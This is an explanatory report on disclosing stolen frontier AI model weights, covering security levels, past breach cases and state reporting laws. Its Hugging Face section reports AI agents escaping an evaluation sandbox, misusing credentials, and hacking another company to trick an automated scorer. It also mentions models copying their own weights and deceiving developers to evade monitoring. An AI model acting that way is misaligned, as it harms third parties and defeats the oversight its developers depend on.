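# Whether to disclose a detected frontier model theft publicly

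## What counts as a frontier model theft, and what choices does disclosure involve?

A frontier model theft is the unauthorised copying of an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The thief normally copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. A developer that discovers such a theft has to decide whom to tell, when, and how much to say. A government that discovers one, for instance through its own spying, faces the same decision. The options range from complete silence to a public statement that names the culprit, though in some places the law limits the choice.

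As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a confirmed theft of the full weights of a leading developer's model. The nearest cases are leaks. RAND (2024), an American research institute whose framework for weight security is widely used, counted one case and arguably a second in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-funded states had never become public.

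### What weights are and what a thief can do with them

A large language model consists of a structure of mathematical operations, called the architecture, and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that those operations use. Training starts with weights that do nothing useful and adjusts them until the model's output is good. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage and are the product of nearly everything the developer spent on data, research and computing time. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

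A thief who has the file avoids those costs. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The architecture is a much smaller piece of information than the weights. Many more employees know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. But a model of several terabytes needs many specialised chips to run, so a state or a large company could use a stolen copy far more easily than a lone hacker.

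The simplest use of a stolen model is to run it in private. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty overview, adds several others. A thief can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to remove its safeguards, so that it helps with requests it used to refuse, such as weapons development. A thief could also sell the copy to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts the price would stay that high if freely available models are only a few months behind. Selling access to the public would probably be unprofitable, because the thief could not match the developer's economies of scale. Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model, if it speeds up AI research, because a country that lags behind could use it to help develop its own next models.

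Banerjee argues that the weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it, unless the training data included internal documents, which the thief could ask the model about. A thief can also generate any amount of output from the copy to train other models, and the developer can't stop this by closing an account.

The developer cannot recall a stolen copy or monitor its use. When customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can log requests, block them or cut a customer off, but the systems that do this are not part of the weights. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, and Fable 5 differs in having a broader set of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who copied those weights would have neither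 model's classifiers. The copy would keep the tendency to refuse, which training does put into the weights, until the thief fine-tuned it away.

Withdrawing the product does not help either. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, points out that a developer can end misuse through its public service by switching the service off, but the risk of theft lasts for as long as the developer possesses the weights. This includes models the public has never heard of. After a successful theft, even deleting the original does not affect the thief's copy.

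### Copying weights, taking secrets, and distillation

Officials and journalists use the word "theft" for three different events, and they call for different responses.

Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission. A thief who exfiltrates a model's weights permanently has the same model as the developer.

Taking code or research secrets gives a thief better means of building models, but the thief still has to pay for training. This material is also harder to guard than weights. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, which nobody can do with terabytes of weights. In September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), though reaching code is different from reaching weights.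 Banerjee expects that an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too, so a developer that announces the loss of either should expect questions about the other.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires access to the service but no break-in. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Anthropic's definition of a "distillation attack": the unauthorised and systematic extraction of a model's outputs to train a separate model, by someone who gets round controls such as regional restrictions. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on tests of skills such as coding and hacking. The resulting model imitates some of the original's abilities. Because the requests pass through the developer's own service, the developer can look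 for the pattern and close the accounts.

The vocabulary blurs these differences. After US agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling American models, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) described the practice as an "attack", in quotation marks. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has called it theft in a remark published in Just Security. RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways to target a model's weights, because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. A headline about a "stolen" model may therefore describe an event in which no weights were taken.

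Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as developers check customers more strictly and defend against distillation, because these measures close off alternatives to outright theft.

### How well developers protect their weights

RAND grades the security of model weights on five levels, set by the strongest class of attacker each should stop. Level 1, roughly what an average technology company has, should stop amateurs. Level 2 should stop professionals who look for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, level 4 the standard operations of states with strong hacking forces, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

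On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House on the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that neither fully meets level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports her view that doing better would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the companies' work on their models.

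Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact grade, but Anthropic has conceded the main point. In its February 2026 risk report, it said its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. In August it added that no frontier developer meets the bar of stopping such attackers. The Financial Times described a weakness and reported no actual theft. Still, developers admit they may fail to keep out the attackers with the most use for a stolen model.

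### What a developer knows when a theft first comes to light

Anthropic's list of its security controls suggests that the first sign of a theft may be a data transfer of unusual size or to an unusual destination. The company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, so that copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice. Copying two terabytes (16 trillion bits) takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but eighteen and a half days under a cap of ten megabits per second.

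A sign of a theft may also be an account that behaves strangely. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, makes privileged users log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. A thief with a stolen password would tend to fail one of these checks. Sometimes a company learns of a problem from outside. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to contractors who were misusing a key to its models. This route stayed open for several weeks, although nobody took weights.

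After an alarm of this kind, the developer may still not know whether the copy is complete. It might see from its logs that half the expected volume of data left the network, but not whether the rest left by another path or in an earlier month. This matters a great deal because a model missing a large part of its weights will not work as the original does.

The developer may not know who stole the model either. The owner of a suspicious account could be the thief or someone whose password was stolen. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, so telling all staff at the start of an investigation may warn the thief. Banerjee's list of possible thieves also includes the model itself, which could copy its own weights to computers where nobody monitors it.

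The intruder may also still be inside the network. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network, go undiscovered for years. The detected transfer could be the latest of several.

Some of these gaps close with time, but others may never close. Banerjee describes one way a developer could recognise its own model later: train it in advance to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any suspicious model that appears. This works only if the thief lets outsiders use the copy. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, because exposure of the theft would harm it diplomatically. If the copy stays inside a state laboratory, the developer could lack proof indefinitely. Anything a developer announces in the first days is therefore a report of a suspicious event, and later findings may force it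 to correct the announcement in either direction.

### The steps of disclosure

Between keeping quiet and accusing a foreign state in public lie several intermediate steps.

| Step | What it involves | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody outside the organisation that found the theft learns of it | Developer or government |
| Confidential report | A government body receives a notice that it does not publish | Developer, or a third party such as a cloud provider |
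| Limited warning | Chosen parties learn of it, such as other developers, software makers or allied governments | Developer or government |
| Public disclosure | Anyone can read that a theft took place, with no culprit named | Developer, government or third party |
| Public attribution | A public statement names the party held responsible | Most often a government; also developers and security firms |

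A developer can combine these. It might file a confidential report and warn two rivals at the same time. A government may also confront the suspected state privately through diplomats, which falls short of public attribution. A developer can mostly move only toward more disclosure, because it cannot withdraw what it has published. A recent example of attribution comes from the neighbouring field of distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that a September 2026 warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies.

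At every step, a developer also chooses when to disclose, and can tell a government within hours and the public a year later. METR compares disclosing the capabilities of unreleased models to disclosing newly found software flaws, which responsible disclosure does not require announcing immediately. The comparison fits a stolen model less well, because delay gives a software manufacturer time to repair a flaw, but a developer cannot undo the copying of weights. Delay after a theft has to serve another purpose, such as giving the developer time to remove the intruder from the network or find out what was taken.

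Whoever discloses a theft also chooses how much technical detail to give, and a larger audience need not get more. A public statement may be one sentence long, while a confidential report may cover how the intruder got in, which model was stolen and how the defender noticed. Such details help others look for the same intruder, but they can also expose sources and methods, meaning how a defender or an intelligence service learned of the theft. The NSA's encryption warning of December 2, 2026 gave a wide audience little detail. As Faisal recounts, the agency told everyone that discoveries by AI companies threatened existing cryptography, while the discoveries remained undisclosed. If the stolen model is unreleased, any announcement of the theft reveals that the model exists. METR notes that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection, and a developer gives that up by announcing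 the theft.

Who can decide whether to disclose a theft depends on who knows about it. The developer will often decide first because it holds the logs of its own network. A government may learn of the theft earlier, for example if its agents see the weights arrive at their destination, and it may withhold the news even from the developer to protect those agents. Neither can guarantee secrecy, because any one of several third parties could make the theft public: the cloud company that hosts the weights, a security firm that investigates the breach, an employee who talks to a journalist, or the thief, who can post the model online.

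## What have AI companies and governments disclosed after past thefts and breaches?

AI companies have mostly disclosed their losses in stages, or after someone else made them public. Six cases between 2023 and late 2026 come closest to the theft of a frontier model. They include a breach that OpenAI kept quiet, a leaked model, a criminal prosecution and an attack that one company's AI agents carried out on another company. None involves the complete weights of a current frontier model, but in each case a company or government had to decide how much to disclose, from saying nothing to publicly naming who was responsible.

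### OpenAI's undisclosed breach of 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article that revealed the breach, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The hacker therefore did not take any model weights.

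OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Two people familiar with the incident told the New York Times that the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no danger to national security, since they took the hacker for a private individual and knew of no links to any foreign state. The state laws that now require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents did not yet exist.

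The OpenAI executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual was the weaker reason for not telling the FBI. A company can often tell from its logs what an intruder opened, but rarely whom the intruder works for. The FBI is better placed to find that out and could have tested the executives' belief. Even if they were right, a private hacker can sell stolen material to a state.

Some employees, however, worried after the breach that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. As the Times described it, the memo was about weak security, not the decision to keep the breach from the public.

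OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, and they disagree about why. He said in an interview, quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, that HR formally warned him for sharing the memo with the board, and that the company later told him the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI told the Times that his concerns did not lead to his departure. It also rejected his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

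The public learned of the breach on July 4, 2024, about fifteen months after the staff meeting. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) treated it as one of OpenAI's two security embarrassments that week, along with a ChatGPT app that stored users' conversations unencrypted. By then the story was about the company's silence and its treatment of a critic as well as the hacker.

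OpenAI's choice is a poor guide to what a developer should do now, because the stakes were lower then. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned her company's latest technology. Models have since become far more capable, as the discoveries behind the NSA's December 2026 encryption warning show.

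### Mistral's leaked model

Mistral, a French developer, could not keep the leak of its model secret because the files were posted publicly. On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unknown language model, "miqu-1-70b", on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat reported that users soon noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, since the company was known for releasing models without fanfare.

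Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a January 31 post on X, which Dataconomy reproduces. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He described the model as an old one that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2, and said the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantising stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets the maker recognise a copy, and it may have helped Mistral trace this one.

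Mensch ended his announcement by telling readers to stay tuned for better models. He left a comment under the files suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove them. A takedown would have achieved little, because other users had already copied and converted the files.

The Mistral leak is the clearest public case of someone releasing a capable model's weights without permission, and Mistral treated it almost as advertising. It could do so because the model was out of date by the company's own standards, Mistral regularly gave away weights anyway, and its CEO, Arthur Mensch, could say what kind of person was responsible within about three days. A developer that sells access to a secret, much more capable model would have none of these advantages. But like Mistral, once a thief had posted the weights, it could only decide whether to confirm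 that they were genuine.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The theft at Google became public when the US government brought criminal charges. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he took more than two thousand pages. They described infrastructure for training large models: Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a custom network card. They did not include any model weights.

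While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google has said it cooperated with law enforcement, though it is unclear when it first contacted the FBI. Fortune (2024) reported on March 6 that Attorney General Merrick Garland was presenting the charges at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco, after agents arrested Ding in California. FBI Director Christopher Wray accused affiliates of Chinese companies of going to great lengths to steal American innovation. The government went directly to public attribution, about three months after Ding's last known download.

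The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. A second, in February 2025, charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. A jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported that Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice president of regulatory affairs, thanked the jury.

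On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage verdicts against Ding but kept the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he noted that nothing at trial had indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

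On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each trade secret count carried a maximum of ten years. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) also lists two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500. In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

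A company loses much of its control over publicity when a theft is prosecuted. Prosecutors choose when to announce the charges, and a trial reveals details the company might prefer to keep private. In Ding's case, the indictment described seven categories of Google's trade secrets. The case also shows the risk of publicly attributing a theft to a state. The government had good evidence of who copied the files and where he hoped to use them, but it could not prove its most serious claim, about the Chinese state, in court. It had been making that claim publicly for eighteen months when the judge rejected it.

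### Fireworks AI's two notices

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, changed its account of a breach considerably within a month. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation. It published a notice three days later and a much fuller one on November 9. The table draws on Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, and 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site DoNews.

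| Subject | Notice of October 9 | Notice of November 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | One, discovered on October 6 | Two, the second on October 23 and 24 |
| Customer accounts | Intruder had used internal credentials; no sign so far of leaked account data | Intruders had reached account and billing information |
| Models and other data | No sign so far of leaked model data | "Secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts |

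The "secrets" were digital keys that give people and programs access to other systems, and DoNews describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. So Fireworks had admitted that intruders reached some weights, though nothing public suggests they belonged to a frontier model. Reports differ on which intrusion exposed what. Bloomberg linked the models to the investigation of the first intrusion. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, linked the datasets and other AI-related data to the second, in which attackers broke into a cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines.

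The October notice may have been honest, since "no sign so far" can accurately describe an investigation three days after an alarm. But a customer could easily have read it as good news, and the second intrusion took place two weeks later. Fireworks detected that intrusion on October 24, according to DoNews, and the public learned of it sixteen days later. By then Fireworks had notified law enforcement and hired Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' investigations team.

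Fireworks attributed the first intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group. The company connected its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Greig cites researchers at Google who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. If the criminals wanted access to resell, they may have taken the unfinished models by accident.

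In *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the workspace company Notion, a Fireworks customer, published a timeline of what Fireworks told it and how it responded. On the evening of November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which Notion found to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data too. It confirmed the final list on November 8, and Notion wrote to the affected customers on November 9. The data included transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI, though most had no label showing who wrote them. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. Notion revised its public timeline on November 12.

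Notion cut the connection after only an incomplete warning, before it had any reason to think that customer data was involved. But it received that warning nine days after the second intrusion and almost four weeks after Fireworks had discovered the first.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber and the coding company Cursor also traced incidents to Fireworks. Uber found that an attacker had used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data. A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered version of a software extension in Cursor's marketplace. Once a breach affects several companies, the first one no longer controls how much the public learns, because the others have their own customers to inform.

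### Public accusations of distillation

AI developers have been most willing to name culprits in cases of distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running large campaigns to extract the abilities of its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic argued that models made this way may lack the safeguards of the original, and that no company could solve the problem alone. It also shared technical signs of the campaigns with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

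The US government followed on September 8, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued their warning about six China-based companies. According to The Next Web, the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Two of the three companies Anthropic had named appeared again, which suggests that public naming had not stopped the practice, although the agencies may have been describing earlier conduct.

China's government has not accepted that distillation is theft. In talks with American officials in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported that November. Developers everywhere do use distillation to make smaller models from their own large ones, and it is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is that the accused companies used fake accounts and violated regional restrictions and terms of service that forbid customers to build competing models. An accused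 company can therefore admit to distillation in general and dispute only how it obtained the outputs. That defense would not work against proof that it held a copy of another company's weights.

Accusing someone of distillation also does the accuser little harm. Anthropic's evidence came from accounts on its own service, so the accusation exposed no spy or secret detection method beyond the company's own monitoring, and Anthropic did not have to admit to a network breach. A developer that announces the theft of its weights admits that its security failed, so openness about distillation is weak evidence that developers would be equally open about stolen weights.

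### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website. Nobody stole a frontier model, but the case is relevant because two companies disclosed it separately and one of them spent five weeks answering demands for more detail.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on July 16, within days of its peak. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company explained that the intruder had got in through a malicious dataset and that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, which left more than 17,000 recorded events. It said it did not know which model had powered the system and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access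 tokens.

OpenAI turned out to be responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) published a statement that its own models had broken out of a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI called the findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do.

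Hugging Face's disclosure may have helped solve the case. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI found the evidence against its own agents on July 20.

People began asking OpenAI for more details almost at once. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) collected several of these requests on July 24. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, requested a detailed transcript and asked whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, posted a list of thirteen points to investigate. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions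 because the investigation was still going on. The company now promised a technical report but gave no date.

OpenAI disclosed the remaining details in stages. On July 28 it named Artifactory as the software whose previously unknown flaw the models had exploited, a detail missing from Hugging Face's first post. Fortune (2026) took this as proof that the public needed more information from every organisation involved. OpenAI also said that the unreleased model was a research prototype never intended for the public, and that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, plus a few more in other evaluations. The next day it announced an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research.

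On August 3, the attorneys general of fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including everything related to its public statements about the intrusion. In the same letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent on behalf of the group, they demanded that OpenAI stop running this kind of hacking evaluation until it could show that it could do so safely. Several of the letter's requests quote OpenAI's own posts. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena on August 24.

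OpenAI published its 37-page report on August 26, the same day as a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood. The reports changed the account OpenAI had given in July. OpenAI had then credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. This was narrowly true because of an alert on July 19, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI had also said in July that the agents were trying to get test solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. About 700 agents took part.

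Even then, Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents and that its report contained no code. Hugging Face's technical account, from late July, had included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

Attorneys general would probably have taken an interest however complete OpenAI's first statement was, because an AI company's models had hacked another company without its knowledge. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent either, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion publicly and reported it to law enforcement. But the first statement did affect the kind of questions people asked. Many were about gaps that readers could see in it, such as how the two models had worked together and which internal controls had failed.

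### How far these cases apply to stolen weights

Any comparison of known cases leaves out breaches that stayed secret. OpenAI's 2023 breach would be missing from the list if two people had not spoken to a newspaper. The six cases therefore cannot show how often developers stay silent, or what happens to those that keep a breach secret.

These cases also don't show how much a warning would help after a theft of weights. Hugging Face's users could replace their access tokens, and Notion could cut its connection to Fireworks, which made the stolen material less useful to the thief. Stolen weights allow no such remedy, so a warning would have to help people defend themselves against whatever the thief does with the model. A closer precedent comes from outside AI. When the security company FireEye had its hacking tools stolen, it published ways to detect them. No AI developer has yet had to attempt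 anything similar.

The cases give better evidence about timing. Four days after its first, milder message, Fireworks told Notion that customer data might be involved. Fireworks' public account took a month to reach its November form, and OpenAI took five weeks to publish its full account of the Hugging Face attack. These investigators could examine their own systems, whereas a developer may be unable to get some of the evidence about stolen weights. A developer that discloses a theft early would do well to state only what it has confirmed and to say which questions are under investigation. Hugging Face did this when it said it did not know which model had attacked it, so it had nothing to retract when the model was later identified.

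Past cases provide the least evidence about attribution. The accusations against Ding and the distilling companies rested at least partly on ordinary business records, such as uploads to a cloud account and customer activity, which prosecutors and Anthropic could describe without exposing an intelligence source. A government that learned of a weights theft only from its spies would risk exposing them by speaking publicly, and no public case shows what it would do.

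## Must a developer report a model theft to the authorities?

Developers in the United States usually don't have to report a model theft that has hurt nobody. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but all three count the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Summaries of these laws often leave out that condition. The European Union comes closer to a general duty, because most leading developers have signed a code of practice that gives them five days to report stolen weights. Other reporting duties depend on a developer's contracts or on what else the thief took.

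A simple hypothetical case shows where each law applies. A thief copies the complete weights of a frontier model from an American developer and takes nothing else. The developer confirms the theft within days, and nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four categories of critical safety incident. The category for theft covers accessing, changing or copying out a frontier model's weights without permission, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A developer therefore doesn't have to report a theft under SB 53 if it causes no death or injury.

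The remaining categories rarely make a theft reportable. One covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. A theft could therefore become reportable later, for example if the stolen copy carried out a cyberattack by itself and caused $2 billion in damage. A fall in the developer's market value would not count toward the $1 billion, because SB 53 excludes losses of equity.

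Another category covers loss of control of a model, but again only if it causes death or injury. The last category applies even without harm, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to report a model that used deception to evade monitoring and copy out its own weights, but not a spy who copied the same weights.

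SB 53 also has a 24-hour rule for emergencies, which has the same gap. It applies once a developer learns of a critical safety incident that could imminently kill or seriously injure someone, but a theft does not become a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. Read literally, SB 53 would not require a developer to call the police even if it learned that terrorists had its weights and planned to use them next week, though it would be reckless not to call.

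The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition, under which a theft of weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Neither law is in force yet. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* and Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* give January 1, 2027 as the starting date for both. The three laws differ mainly in what a developer must do once a theft has injured someone.

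| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
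| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Open to public-records requests | No | No | No |
| First annual summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A first fine could be at most 0.2% of a developer's revenue, so the fine itself is a weak reason to report.

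These deadlines are hard to apply to stolen weights. The developer cannot monitor the copy, so it may never learn that the copy contributed to an injury. If investigators traced an attack to the stolen model a year later, the reporting period would begin only then, long after a warning would have been most useful.

A report would normally stay confidential. The states may pass it to other parts of government, and California and Illinois must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they do. The annual summaries contain only anonymous, combined figures. Readers might still guess which company a summary described because there are few frontier developers, but the summaries must omit anything that would compromise a developer's security.

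A developer can also report a theft voluntarily, but the report is less certain to stay confidential. The exemptions from public-records laws cover reports of critical safety incidents. A theft that has injured nobody does not qualify, so a journalist who requested the report could argue that the exemption did not apply. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might still protect it. It may be safer to notify the FBI first, since federal law protects records whose release could interfere with an investigation.

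Even where the laws allow silence, they restrict what a developer can say. All three prohibit materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew of a theft and kept telling customers that its weights had never been stolen could break this rule. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights, and they can face a penalty for not following it (in Illinois, the framework requirement starts in 2028). If a developer's framework promised to notify the authorities of any theft, the state could enforce that promise.

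SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a developer built the stolen model for a federal agency, a secrecy clause in the contract might therefore override the duty to report the theft to California, even if someone was injured.

### Why many summaries are wrong

Summaries of these laws can easily leave readers thinking that any theft of weights is reportable, whether or not it causes injury. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists unauthorised access to model weights as a reportable event in Illinois but omits the injury condition. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a detailed table for the Future of Privacy Forum, quotes the condition but also remarks that the New York law requires action without confirmed harm. That is true when a model deceives its developer,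 but not when its weights are stolen.

Earlier drafts probably caused much of the confusion. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft, unauthorised access and escape of weights. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an event counted only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm occurred. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, wrote at the time that companies would have to disclose the theft of a dangerous model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the basis of amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The rewritten text became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026). Summaries of the older version are still online.

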